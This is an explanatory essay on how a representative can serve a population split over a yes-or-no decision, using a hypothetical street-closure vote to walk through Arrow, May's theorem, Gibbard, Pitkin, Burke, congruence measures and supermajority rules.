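# Representing a population divided over a yes-or-no choice

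## One yes-or-no decision and two opposed sides

A representative is a person or body that decides on behalf of others, as councillors, members of parliament, union negotiators and school governors do. Those others are the representative's constituents, including the ones who never vote. Constituents usually want different things, and a representative can often give each of them something by dividing money or writing exceptions into a law. But some decisions are yes or no, such as whether a country joins a treaty or a council grants planning permission. Whichever answer the representative gives, the constituents who wanted the other one lose. Political theorists and economists have long asked what it could mean to represent those constituents too. The builders of AI systems now face a version of this question, because one system has to serve a great many people who disagree.

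Most of the exact vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individuals' votes, preferences or welfare into one decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the subject in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it a general method in the twentieth century.

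### A street and a hundred residents

A town of 100 people must decide whether to close its main street to cars. Sixty residents want to close it, and each would gain 1 unit of welfare from a quieter and safer street. Forty want to keep it open, and each would lose 3 units if it closed, for example because they cannot walk far or because they run shops that depend on passing trade. If the street stays open, nobody gains or loses. Closing it would therefore produce a total gain of 60 units and a total loss of 120. The town council has to say yes or no on behalf of all 100, whether it sees itself as a delegate who does what residents ask or as a trustee who does what it judges best for them.

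A yes-or-no decision is a binary choice, meaning a choice between exactly two options. Each resident's preference is only a ranking of the two. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow explains that a person ranking any pair of options prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. The ranking does not include how strongly a person prefers one option to the other.

Intensity is how strongly a person feels about which option wins. A stake is how much the choice changes a person's interests, regardless of how they feel, and it equals the difference in welfare between the option that is better for them and the one that is worse. Each supporter of closing has a stake of 1 and each opponent a stake of 3. Stake and intensity often go together, but not always. A resident on the far edge of town who hates cars may feel strongly about the plan but have little at stake because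 they hardly ever visit the main street. A shopkeeper may have a large stake but care little about the plan because she has not yet worked out how it would affect her takings.

Weighing one person's gain of 1 against another's loss of 3 assumes that a unit of welfare means the same for both. Arrow held that such comparisons between people have no meaning. On his view, all there is to know is that 60 residents rank closing first and 40 rank it last. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, arguing that rankings alone give too little information for good social decisions and that someone judging what is best for a society may need to compare welfare across people. The street example relies on Sen's view. Nobody could measure a 1 and a 3 precisely in a real town, but most people believe they can tell that a ruined business is worse than a noisy walk home, and the example needs little more than that.

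An aggregation rule turns the residents' votes into one decision. A vote to close the street counts as 1, and a vote to keep it open counts as −1. Under majority rule, the street closes if the votes add up to more than zero. Here the total is 60 − 40 = 20, so it closes. Weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by a weight before adding. If each opponent has a weight of 3 and each supporter a weight of 1, the total is 60 − 120 = −60, and the street stays open. Under a dictatorship, one fixed resident's vote decides the outcome, however the other 99 vote.

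The same hundred votes thus lead to opposite decisions under different rules, and the number of possible rules is enormous. Two voters can produce four combinations of votes. If a rule assigns "close", "open" or "tie" to each combination, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. Three voters can produce eight combinations, which allows 6,561 rules, and for a town of 100 the number of rules is 3 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Most of these rules are absurd, such as one that closes the street if the number of yes votes is prime. Still, a representative who picks a rule needs a reason for it. The mathematician Kenneth May offered one for majority rule in 1952, when he proved that it is the only rule that meets four plausible conditions of fair procedure.

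### What the two sides disagree about

Forty people may vote against sixty for different reasons. Some of the disagreement may be about facts, such as whether the shops will lose trade or whether the traffic will move to the road past the school. A vote on such questions pools evidence. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

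A majority can be strong evidence that its view is correct. Suppose each of 100 residents independently has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether trade will fall. A split of 60 to 40 is then about 3,300 times as likely if the sixty are right as if the forty are (1.5 to the power 20). Anyone among the forty who accepts those assumptions should change their mind. But real towns seldom meet the assumptions. If most residents take their view from a few loud neighbours, the majority is about as reliable as those neighbours, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

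Residents may also agree on every forecast but disagree about what is good for everyone. One thinks a street where children can play makes the town better for everyone, including drivers. Another thinks a town should be easy to get around, and would think so even if she had never owned a car. Both are arguing for what they see as the common good rather than for their own interests.

Other residents share the sixty's forecasts and their picture of a good town, but would be worse off if the street closed. They disagree with the sixty about whose interests should give way. A pharmacist, for example, may agree that the closed street would be lovelier and still not want to lose customers for the sake of other people's evening walks.

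Arrow drew a related distinction between a person's tastes, which rank outcomes by what the person directly consumes, and the person's values, which also take in general standards such as equity. He did not think the distinction was sharp, since enjoying a neighbour's well-kept lawn could count as either. He also saw that somebody has to decide which preferences count. A landowner may object to factory smoke on his land and object just as strongly to the religion of people on another continent. The two objections have the same form, so dismissing one of them is a value judgment. Similarly, the council has to decide whether to count the distaste that the car-hater on the edge of town feels for other people's driving.

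Full information would end the disagreement about facts but not the other two. Crocker (2014) gives a simple example of a dispute that discussion does not resolve. Two castaways, Ann and Bif, can cut down a palm and swim for safety together, or keep the palm for shade and watch for a ship. Neither claims to know more than the other, but they differ over which risk they would rather run and how they would rather die if it came to that. They still disagree after talking it through, and no compromise exists. In the street example, too, the gains and losses would remain the same if everyone knew all the facts, and the forty have made no mistake that more information could correct.

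### Why two options are a special case

Social choice theory is famous for its impossibility results, and a reader who has heard of them might expect the town's trouble to be an instance. It is not one, and adding a third option shows why. Let the council also consider closing the street at weekends only. Suppose the residents rank the three options like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
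|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | open | weekends | closed |
| 30 | weekends | closed | open |
| 30 | closed | open | weekends |

As in the original split, 60 residents prefer closed to open, but 70 prefer open to weekends and 70 prefer weekends to closed. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident's ranking is consistent.

If the council takes the options two at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes picks the winner. The street ends up closed if the first vote is between "open" and "weekends", but open if the first vote is between "closed" and "weekends". Arrow pointed to an example with the same structure in the United States Congress, which was considering three options for federal aid to state education: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools.

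Arrow then showed that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He asked for a method that turns any set of individual rankings into one group ranking without circles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's preference between two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences may always prevail. He proved that no method meets all these modest-looking demands when there are "more than two alternatives", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* states the condition.

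Majority rule easily meets the demands when there are only two options. There is only one comparison to make, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and no third option can affect the result. A unanimous town gets what it wants, and no resident in a town of 100 can impose a choice on the other 99.

Another famous result concerns manipulation, in which voters misreport their preferences to get an outcome they like better than the one honest voting would bring. With three options, the forty can do this. If the council first votes on open against weekends, and then puts the winner against closed, honest votes lead to closure, which the forty like least. But if at least 21 of them vote for weekends in the first round, weekends wins both rounds and they get their second choice.

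Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that every significant voting system without an element of chance gives some voter an opportunity to manipulate the outcome in some situation. Gibbard (1977) restated the result with its exceptions in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. A scheme that uses ranked ballots to pick a single winner without chance is open to manipulation by a single voter unless it guarantees one person their first choice among the possible outcomes or allows no more than two possible outcomes.

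The street falls under that last exception. A resident who wants it open can only hurt herself by voting to close it. But not every rule with two outcomes encourages honest voting. If the option with fewer votes won, residents would do better by voting against their own wishes. If the council asked residents to state their losses and then added up the answers, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

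The town can reach a coherent decision through honest votes and still leave the forty with a complaint, because each of them loses 3 units so that others can gain 1 apiece. If the council keeps the street open instead, sixty people go without something they wanted and had the votes to get. No way of counting votes removes both complaints, because each option favors one group at the other's expense.

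The council may be able to change the options, since few choices are binary by nature. In many towns, a weekend closure would be worth considering before one side has to lose outright. But each added option brings back the problems of circular majorities and tactical voting, and the council must still adopt or reject its final proposal.

### Declining to decide

A council that finds the question too painful might adjourn without a vote, but cars would still use the street the next morning, so for the sixty the result would be the same as a no. The formal definition of majority rule allows a third result, a tie. Since the street must be either open or closed to cars, a town that split 50 to 50 would still need a way to decide which. Gibbard likewise argued that it makes no sense to study any voting scheme that allows ties without also studying how those ties are broken.

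A more principled form of restraint is to act only when nobody would be worse off. In the example, this rule forbids closing the street whatever the vote, because closing it would hurt forty people. The other sixty could not compensate them, even if welfare could be transferred as easily as money, because the sixty gain 60 units in total and the forty lose 120. Arrow saw no reason to limit a society to changes that injure no one, "unless the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds".

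Keeping the street open counts as 0 in the example because the street is open today, and that zero can hide how much the starting point affects the result. If the town had closed the street ten years ago, opening it would make sixty people worse off by 1 unit each and forty people better off by 3 each, and a rule against hurting anyone would now keep the cars out. There are sometimes good reasons to favour one side of a question in advance, as courts do when they presume a defendant innocent. A town needs a reason of that sort to favour its present arrangements, beyond the fact that they are already in place.

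### What the example leaves open

MacIver (2016) tests whether the number of people on each side settles the matter by imagining a population in which 51 per cent vote for a bill that will kill the other 49 per cent. He asks whether it would make a difference if the split were 90 to 10 or 99 to 1, or if the losers faced only financial ruin or moderate inconvenience. Hardly anyone would accept the killing because of the count, or let a moderate inconvenience to the few block everything that the many want. This suggests that the size of the loss matters too. The forty residents with 3 units at stake are somewhere between MacIver's extremes.

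Who votes may also matter. If 25 of the 60 supporters stay at home, the count is 35 to 40 and the street stays open, although nobody's welfare or wishes have changed. Past decisions may matter too. MacIver also describes nine friends who meet regularly for dinner, five of them fond of pizza and four of barbecue. If they vote afresh each time and everyone votes by taste, the group will never eat barbecue. Similarly, if the forty who want to keep the street open also lost last year's vote on the car park and an earlier one on the bypass, they may have a stronger claim to win this one.

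## What it is to represent people who disagree

Suppose the rest of the council is evenly divided over the street, and one councillor, who represents the whole town, has the deciding vote. Of her hundred constituents, sixty want her to vote yes and forty want her to vote no. Whether she can represent all of them depends on what it means to represent someone, and political theorists have given several answers.

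Most accounts of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin took representing to mean "making present again", so that citizens' voices, opinions and perspectives are present in policymaking. She then looked at how people use the word and distinguished four views of representation: formalistic, symbolic, descriptive and substantive.

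### Pitkin's four views on the main street

The formalistic view sets two institutional conditions for representation, authorization and accountability. Authorization is the process by which a representative gets her office, and accountability is her constituents' power to punish her, usually by voting her out. The councillor meets both conditions. The town elected her under rules that applied to everyone, including residents who voted for somebody else, and it can replace her at the next election. But she would meet both conditions whichever way she voted on the street. Pitkin complained that formalistic theorists set no standard for what a representative does once in office. Accountability also works unevenly in a divided town. If the street were the only issue at the next election, only the sixty would have enough votes to remove her for deciding against them.

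A representative may also stand for people as a symbol, as a flag stands for a country. She represents them in this sense if they accept her as standing for them, so a well-liked councillor could represent all hundred residents. She might close the street and still be liked by the forty, even though each of them would be 3 units worse off.

Descriptive representation means that representatives look like the people they represent or share their interests and experiences. A ten-member council with six members who want the street closed and four who want it open closely resembles the town, but its single yes-or-no decision cannot. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020), in *Measuring representation*, connect this ideal with a liberal tradition that includes minorities in policy-making to protect them from the majority. The ideal's weakness, they say, is that the assembly must at some stage turn its range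 of opinions into a policy, which may be a zero-sum choice, in which one side gains what the other loses. They call the hope that deliberation will then arrive at the common good "more wishful thinking than a logical necessity". The four councillors can still make the six listen to the pharmacist before the vote, and may win a concession from them.

Substantive representation means acting for people, and is judged by whether the representative serves their interests. Theorists disagree over whether those interests are whatever people say they want or something an observer could establish objectively. The councillor cannot serve everyone's interests on either view. Pitkin wrote that a representative should promote the interest of the represented while treating them as capable of judgment, and act so that they do not object to what she does in their name. Pitkin describes the represented as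 if they were one person. A lawyer with one client can usually meet this standard, but a councillor with a hundred constituents on two sides knows that somebody will object.

### Delegates and trustees

An older dispute concerns how closely representatives should follow their constituents' wishes. Edmund Burke made the classic case for representatives as trustees, who use their own judgment, in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of 3 November 1774. He had just won one of the city's two seats in the House of Commons, and his colleague had supported letting voters give their members binding instructions. Burke replied that constituents' wishes should carry great weight, but that a representative owes them not only his industry but also his judgment: he "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

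He had two main arguments. He conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail over his. But he thought it was a matter of reason, and that it was unreasonable to settle the conclusion before the discussion, or to leave the decision to people perhaps three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments. He also held that Parliament was "a deliberative assembly of one nation, with one interest, that of the whole", rather than a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests.

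The delegate model breaks down in the street example because the councillor has two contrary sets of instructions. She could obey the larger group, and Pitkin described the delegate as someone who must vote as a majority of the constituents would. But that treats the hundred people as if they were one constituent who holds the majority's opinion. The delegate model was attractive because representatives do what the people who sent them want, and here the councillor would be doing what only sixty of them want. There may be good reasons to let the larger group prevail, but they are reasons for majority rule and don't follow from the idea of carrying out instructions.

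A trustee does better when residents disagree about facts or about what makes a good town, because she can read the surveys and listen to the arguments. When their interests conflict, there is no single interest of the whole town for her to discover. One trustee might add up the gains and losses, get a total of −60 and vote no. Another, equally conscientious, might put children's safety above shopkeepers' takings and vote yes. Both have to rank one group's good against another's, and a trustee who is told only to use her judgment has not been told how to do that.

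Burke advised that if the voters of one place have an interest "evidently opposite to the real good of the rest of the community", their member should not promote it. He was thinking of a conflict between Bristol and the nation, where the advice has some force because Bristol was a small part of a large country. In a conflict within the town, the advice counts against both answers, since either one goes against the interests of one group.

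Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that the contrast between delegates and trustees conflates three distinctions. Lawmakers may aim at the good of everyone or of only some people, they may rely on their own judgment or on someone else's, and they may be more or less responsive to the threat of losing office. These can combine in different ways. One councillor might use her own judgment only to benefit the shopkeepers, and another might follow a residents' poll because she thinks polls are the best guide to the good of all. Burke and his colleague were arguing mostly about whose judgment to use. The street example raises a question about aims, which would remain even if the councillor and every resident had equally good judgment.

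Pitkin thought both sides of the old dispute were right. The represented must be present in what the representative does and yet absent, since the representative acts in their place. Pitkin called this paradoxical and wanted to keep the paradox. On her account, a representative need not carry out constituents' wishes, but those wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant", and no serious conflict between representative and constituents should persist. In the street example, though, the conflict is between constituents. The sixty and the forty would still disagree even if the councillor agreed completely with the sixty.

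Nadia Urbinati sees representatives as advocates, whose proper work is to carry their constituents' disputes into the assembly rather than add them up beforehand. Jane Mansbridge notes that people can find such an advocate outside their own district, which she calls surrogate representation. Both accounts suit a council with many members, where someone can argue for the forty even if most members are against them. They are less help to the councillor with the last vote, who must choose after hearing all the advocates.

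### Three things that representing everyone could mean

In the strictest sense, to represent people is to vote as each of them wishes. A councillor can do this only if her town is unanimous, so she cannot keep a promise to do it for a divided town.

Representing everyone could instead mean giving each person's interests due weight, including the interests of those who lose. Suppose each of the forty stood to lose only 1 unit, the same as each supporter stood to gain. The councillor could count every resident's interests equally, find a net gain of 20, and close the street, and the forty could not say that she had left them out. One way to check is to ask what she would have done if the stakes had been different. If she would have closed the street however much the forty stood to lose, she gave their interests no weight.

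People also disagree about how much weight each person's welfare should get. Counting each unit of welfare equally leads to a no in the original example. A councillor who gave extra weight to the worst-off residents would first have to find out which side those residents were on. A councillor who thought that nobody should bear a heavy loss for the sake of other people's small gains might vote no without adding up the gains and losses.

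The remaining possibility is to follow a procedure that each resident can accept, meaning roughly that people on both sides have good reason to agree to it before they know the outcome. Requiring every resident to actually accept it would let one stubborn resident veto any procedure. A resident may hate the closure and still think that an open vote was a fair way to settle it, though she has less reason to think so if she loses every vote for the next twenty years.

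A decision can meet one of these two standards and fail the other. If the council holds a well-run referendum and closes the street by 60 to 40, it follows a procedure that many people would accept, but the procedure doesn't account for how much the minority loses. A councillor who privately estimates everyone's stakes and keeps the street open has weighed those losses, but the majority never agreed to let her estimates override their votes.

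### What the losing side is owed

The explanation the losers can ask for depends on what representing them means. If it means matching their wishes, the councillor can say little more than that she failed them because other people wanted the opposite. That may be honest, but it gives them no reason to think the decision was right.

If representing people means giving their interests due weight, a councillor owes those she votes against an account of what she thought they would lose and why something else mattered more. If she votes to close the street, she cannot truthfully tell the forty that the town as a whole gains, so she would have to argue that the estimates are wrong or that something besides total welfare justifies the closure. Admitting that the forty lose also gives her a reason to ask the council for disabled parking round the corner or early-morning deliveries. If she votes no,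 she owes the sixty an explanation of why their larger numbers did not decide the matter.

If representation meant following an acceptable procedure, she should be able to explain why the forty had reason to accept the method and show that the council followed it. She would not have to claim that closing the street is the better choice. A resident who missed the hearing because the council gave only two days' notice has a complaint even if the decision was wise.

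Mansbridge distinguishes two ways of giving such an account. In narrative accountability, the representative explains and the constituents listen, and her example is the written opinions of the US Supreme Court. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions. A letter to the shopkeepers after the vote is narrative, while a meeting beforehand, at which the pharmacist can challenge the council's estimate of her lost trade, is deliberative and might change the decision. Burke's speech is an awkward case because, although it was frank about how he meant to behave, he gave it after the poll had closed, so voters who disliked it could do nothing until the next election.

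Giving reasons treats the losers as people who can judge an argument, which is part of what Pitkin asked of a representative, but it is not enough. An explanation takes the council very little effort and restores none of the 3 units, and a council could send the same forty people a courteous letter after every defeat. Reasons are worth most when they could have affected the vote. If the councillor would have closed the street whatever the evidence showed, her account of the evidence does not explain why the forty lost.

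### Congruence and responsiveness

Political scientists who want to know how well real legislators represent people usually measure one of two things. Congruence is agreement between what a representative does and what constituents want. For a single yes-or-no vote, the usual score is 1 if the legislator voted with the majority of the constituents and 0 otherwise. Responsiveness is how much representatives' actions vary with constituents' opinions, either between districts or over time. Researchers estimate it by fitting a line,

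Y = α + βY\* + e,

where Y is the legislator's vote, Y\* is what constituents want, for example the percentage in favour, and e is the error. The slope β is the responsiveness. If legislators ignored their constituents, it would be zero.

A government can have either congruence or responsiveness without the other, as Matsusaka (2025) shows with an example in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*. Two states each have a minimum wage of $11. In the first, citizens used to want $10 and now want $11, and the government does nothing. In the second, citizens used to want $8 and now want $9, and the government raises the minimum wage to $12. The second government has responded perfectly to the one-dollar change, but its policy is now $3 above what its citizens want, while the unresponsive government has exactly the right policy. Hänni and Beyer, in *Two Sides of the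 Same Coin?*, propose a combined concept, "congruent responsiveness". For a single decision like the street, only congruence makes sense, because responsiveness requires comparing several places or dates.

Measuring congruence requires knowing what a district's voters think of a particular law, and polls rarely go into such detail. Matsusaka, in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, used referendum results instead. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed. He gathered 33 laws challenged this way in 10 states, on subjects from same-sex marriage to plastic bags, and compared 4,192 legislators' votes with the referendum results in their districts.

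Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The figure was about 80 per cent for laws that voters upheld and 49 per cent for laws they repealed. Because citizens are more likely to challenge laws they think legislators got wrong, Matsusaka thinks the rate for legislation in general is at least 66 per cent.

Matsusaka also compared each legislator's ideology with the district's opinion on the law. When the two agreed, legislators voted with the district's majority 93 per cent of the time. When they conflicted, legislators followed their ideology 72 per cent of the time. Ignorance of local opinion does not seem to explain this, because legislators behaved much the same way in districts where more than 70 per cent of voters took the other side. In Alaska, voters banned hunting wolves from aircraft, and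 less than four years later the legislature passed a law to allow it again. About half the legislators voted against the majority in their own districts. The ideology scores come from legislators' past votes, which may already reflect pressure from constituents or parties, but Matsusaka got similar results using party membership instead.

Close elections, term limits and press attention did not reliably predict congruence either. Matsusaka concludes that elections work mainly by selection. Voters choose someone who thinks as most of them do, and who then votes by conviction. This serves a district's majority on most issues, but the minority gets a legislator whom others chose because she agrees with the majority. The figures also do not show that legislators are trustees in Burke's sense, since someone who follows an ideology may not have weighed the good of the whole.

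Matsusaka used the same 4,192 votes to calculate responsiveness and congruence for each law in each chamber. Across the 66 pairs of figures, responsiveness explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in congruence. California's senate, for example, had 100 per cent congruence on one law and 39 per cent on another, but its responsiveness was higher on the second.

Scudder, a political theorist, and Grillos, an empirical political scientist, argue that neither zero responsiveness nor full congruence can be the benchmark for how closely representatives should match citizens' views. Some agreement arises simply because citizens and representatives already think alike, and perfect agreement may be undesirable if it means the tyranny of a majority.

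### Counting every citizen

Matsusaka defines a citizen as represented if the legislator votes as that citizen would have voted if informed about the law. But he scores each vote against the district's majority. In a district that splits 52 to 48, a vote with the majority counts as congruent, even though it leaves 48 per cent of citizens unrepresented by his definition. A congruence of 66 per cent would mean that legislators had matched the wishes of about 51 per cent of voters if every district in his study had split that way, and about 60 per cent if every district had split 80 to 20.

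A legislator can side with the majority more often than another and still match fewer individual wishes. One who always votes with the majority, in a district that splits 52 to 48, matches 52 per cent of individual wishes. One who does so only 70 per cent of the time, in a district that splits 80 to 20, matches 62 per cent. Matsusaka mentions an alternative measure that would show this difference by comparing the legislator's vote with the percentage of constituents in favour.

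Golder and Stramski (2010), in *Ideological Congruence and Electoral Institutions*, showed that findings about congruence can depend on how scholars define and measure it. They worked with positions on a scale, such as left to right. One of their measures is the distance between the representative and the median citizen, who has half of the others on each side. Another is the average distance between the representative and every citizen, with a relative version that allows for how far apart the citizens are. They also proposed comparing all the citizens with all the representatives. At each point on the scale, the researcher finds the gap between the share of citizens and the share of representatives at or below that point, then adds up the gaps. A total of zero means that the legislature's positions mirror the population's.

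Averages can hide the divisions that this last method detects. Louwerse and Andeweg cite a 1971 Dutch survey that placed opinions on abortion on a seven-point scale. The averages for three religious parties were close, at 3.76 for their voters and 3.57 for their deputies. But almost 45 per cent of the voters, and none of the deputies, were at the two extremes of the scale.

Proportional electoral systems, which give parties seats in proportion to their votes, seem to produce parliaments that mirror voters somewhat better, though studies disagree. Louwerse and Andeweg find no such advantage when they compare voters with governments instead of parliaments. They think this is because these parliaments also pass most bills by simple majority.

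The street works the same way. Let 0 stand for an open street and 1 for a closed one. The council of six and four mirrors the town perfectly, with a difference of zero, but its decision cannot:

| Measure | Street closes | Street stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the median resident | 0 | 1 |
| Average distance from all residents | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Difference between the decision and the whole spread of opinion | 0.4 | 0.6 |
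| Change in total welfare | −60 | 0 |

When there is one decision with two options, comparing the whole spread of opinion gives the same number as the average distance, which is the share of residents who do not get what they want. All three distances are smaller if the street is closed. Leaving it open does better only on the welfare total, which counts how much each resident has at stake.

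## Majority rule and the veto

If the council closes the street because sixty residents voted for it and forty against, the forty can ask why the majority should decide. Defenders of majority rule have offered several reasons, each based on assumptions that may not hold in a given town.

### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gave a reason that appeals to fair procedure. He considered rules for choosing between two options, where each voter supports one, supports the other or abstains. He set four conditions:

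- The rule gives a definite result. Every possible combination of votes leads to exactly one outcome, which may be a tie.
- The rule is anonymous. Only the number of votes on each side matters, so if a shopkeeper and a supporter of the closure swapped votes, the outcome would stay the same.
- The rule is neutral between the options. If every voter switched sides, the outcome would switch too.
- The rule is positively responsive. If the outcome is a tie or a decision to close the street, and one voter then moves towards closing it while nobody else changes, the street closes.

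May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Checking that majority rule meets them is easy. To see that no other rule can, we can take any rule that meets them and apply it to the town's hundred residents.

1. By anonymity, the rule can use only the totals. Any two votes that split 50 to 50 must have the same outcome, even if different people are on each side.
2. Suppose a 50–50 vote closed the street. If everyone then switched sides, neutrality would require the street to stay open. But the new vote also splits 50 to 50, so by step 1 the street would have to close. A rule with definite results cannot do both. The same contradiction follows if a 50–50 vote kept the street open, so a 50–50 vote must be a tie.
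3. Now let one opponent change her mind. The vote is 51 to 49, and positive responsiveness breaks the tie in favour of closing. If a second opponent changes his mind, the street still closes, and after ten such changes the vote is 60 to 40. The same reasoning covers every larger majority for closing.
4. A vote of 40 to 60 is the 60–40 vote with everyone's side switched. By neutrality, the street stays open.

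The steps also work with an odd number of voters. In a town of 101, the tie in step 2 is 50 to 50 with one person abstaining, and that person breaks the tie by voting.

None of the four conditions is redundant. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives a rule that breaks each one while keeping the other three:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| The majority wins, but a tied vote adopts both options | Definite result |
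| The majority wins, but one person's vote counts twice | Anonymity |
| Change needs two-thirds of the votes | Neutrality |
| Neither option wins unless everyone agrees | Positive responsiveness |

### What critics of the conditions deny

Each condition rests on a moral claim, and a critic of majority rule has to reject at least one of them. Requiring a definite result for every possible set of votes implies that a procedure should accept whatever opinions people hold. People who believe in individual rights deny this for some proposals. They would not allow a vote on MacIver's bill to kill 49 per cent of the population, however the votes were counted. Supporters of lottery voting also reject the requirement of a definite result, because they would let the same votes lead to different outcomes on different days.

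Anonymity expresses the idea that voters are equals. Many organisations do without it. Novak (2014), in *Majority Rule*, mentions housing cooperatives that allot votes by square metres and international bodies that allot them by population or national income. Anyone who thinks the forty should have more say because they have more to lose also rejects anonymity.

A voting rule can treat voters as equals without satisfying anonymity, because anonymity requires more than equal treatment. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) shows that a rule can give all voters identical roles and still let a small group win. For example, 55 voters could be divided into five wards of 11, where each ward decides by majority and the option that carries most wards wins. No voter has a better position than any other, yet six voters in each of three wards, 18 in all, can defeat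 the other 37. The paper also shows that under rules of this kind the smallest winning group can be a tiny fraction of a large population, but never smaller than the square root of the population, which is 1,000 people in a city of a million.

Neutrality implies that neither option deserves a head start. Anyone who thinks that change should carry a burden of proof disagrees.

Positive responsiveness lets one person's change of mind break a tie. Requiring, say, 60 votes to win would rule out a result like 51 to 49, which a critic might consider too close to count as a decision. That works for a committee that can leave a question unanswered, but on the main street it would favour the cars, which would stay if neither side won.

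Someone who accepts all four conditions may still want more than the theorem provides. Novak objects that procedural arguments leave out the central feature of majority rule, which is that the minority submits. The proof compares ways of counting votes, but it gives the forty no separate reason to obey the result.

### The chance of being on the winning side

A resident with no views about fair procedure may still care how often she gets her way. The political scientist Douglas Rae argued that majority rule serves this interest best, and Taylor (1969) proved it mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. If each voter is as likely to want a change as to oppose it, and voters' positions are independent of one another, majority rule gives every voter the highest possible chance of being on the winning side.

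Under majority rule, a voter in a group of five gets her way if at least two of the other four agree with her. Those four can vote in 16 equally likely ways. In one of these nobody agrees with her, and in four exactly one person does. At least two agree in the remaining 11, so her chance of getting her way is 11/16, or about 0.69.

Now suppose that change needs unanimity. Half the time she opposes the change and gets her way. The other half she wants it, and succeeds only if all four others want it too, which happens one time in 16. Her overall chance of getting her way is 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32, or about 0.53. If change needs four votes out of five, her chance is about 0.63.

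Majority rule always gives the larger group its choice, so no other rule can satisfy more people in any given vote. If everyone is equally likely to belong to the larger group, everyone benefits equally. The advantage of majority rule shrinks as the number of voters grows. In a town of 101 voters, a resident's chance of getting the outcome they want is about 0.54 under majority rule and 0.50 under unanimity.

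A fixed bloc breaks the assumption that voters' positions are independent. Suppose three of the five voters always vote together, and so do the other two. Each bloc is still equally likely to want or oppose a change, and decides independently of the other. Under majority rule the three always win, while the two win only when they agree with the three, which is half the time. If change needed unanimity, each bloc would get its way whenever it opposed a change and whenever both blocs wanted one, giving every voter a 0.75 chance of getting their way. Majority rule still satisfies more people on average, with 0.8 against 0.75, but the smaller bloc would do better with a veto. If the two blocs always disagreed, the smaller one would be a persistent minority that never won under majority rule.

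Rae also treats every win as equally valuable, so the argument does not cover a town where the losers have three times as much at stake as the winners.

### Majorities as evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem supports majorities on questions of fact, but only if voters judge better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if they do worse than chance, a majority is less reliable than a single voter. Small differences in competence can have large effects. With 10,000 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is 51 per cent likely to be right, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each is 49 per cent likely to be right.

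The theorem does not help with a conflict of interest, in which the sixty and the forty may all be right about what is good for them. Counting their votes shows how many people would gain, but is no evidence that the others should bear the loss.

### Requiring more than a majority

Anyone who gives up neutrality can require a supermajority, a share of the votes larger than half, before anything changes. This gives any large enough group a veto, the power to block a change without anyone else's help. If closing the street takes 67 votes out of 100, any 34 residents can prevent it, and if it takes all 100, any one resident can. The United States Senate needs 60 of its 100 members to end a filibuster, in which opponents of a bill hold it up by prolonging debate.

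The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended such rules as protection for people's existing rights, since nobody can take anything from a person whose consent is necessary. They accepted that unanimity is often too hard to reach, and thought supermajorities could be the next best thing. A two-thirds rule would protect both the forty and the 49 per cent in MacIver's example.

Rae objected that unanimity minimises people's expected losses only if an unwanted change harms them far more than failing to get a change they need. To make this exact, suppose a change would harm each opponent by c units and benefit each supporter by 1 unit. It does more good than harm only if supporters outnumber opponents by more than c to 1, so it should need more than c/(1 + c) of the votes. If c is 1, that means a simple majority. On the main street c is 3, so closing should need more than three-quarters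 of the votes, and sixty are not enough. For a group of five, unanimity is the best requirement only if c is greater than 4.

This justifies requiring a supermajority when change is riskier than keeping the status quo, as it may be when a council wants to demolish a building that it could never replace. But c varies from one decision to the next, and a constitution usually fixes one threshold for a whole class of decisions. Critics call the usual figures arbitrary, and it is hard to say why a rule should require 67 per cent rather than 62. Novak notes that some thresholds come out of long political negotiations, particularly in international organisations. A figure reached that way isn't necessarily a good one.

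A veto also protects only those who like things as they are. If a minority of wheelchair users wanted the council to put ramps on the main street, they would need 67 votes under a two-thirds rule instead of 51. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, argued in the 1840s that each major class of people in a society should have to consent before the government acted. At the time, equal numbers of northern and southern states in the Senate gave the South an effective veto. That veto protected the minority who owned slaves and made it harder to help the people they enslaved. In the twentieth century, southern senators used the filibuster to obstruct civil rights bills.

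### Whether majority rule protects minorities better

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that majority rule, despite its reputation, protects the worst-off minority better than any supermajority rule. He asks what rule a person would choose if she knew neither her own interests nor what the existing arrangements would be. She would most fear an outcome that she hated and could not overturn, even with allies. Under majority rule, she would need just over half the voters on her side to overturn it. Raising that number can add to the outcomes she might be stuck with but can never remove any, so the worst case under a higher requirement is at least as bad as under a lower one. The requirement cannot drop below a majority, because two opposing groups could then both claim to have won.

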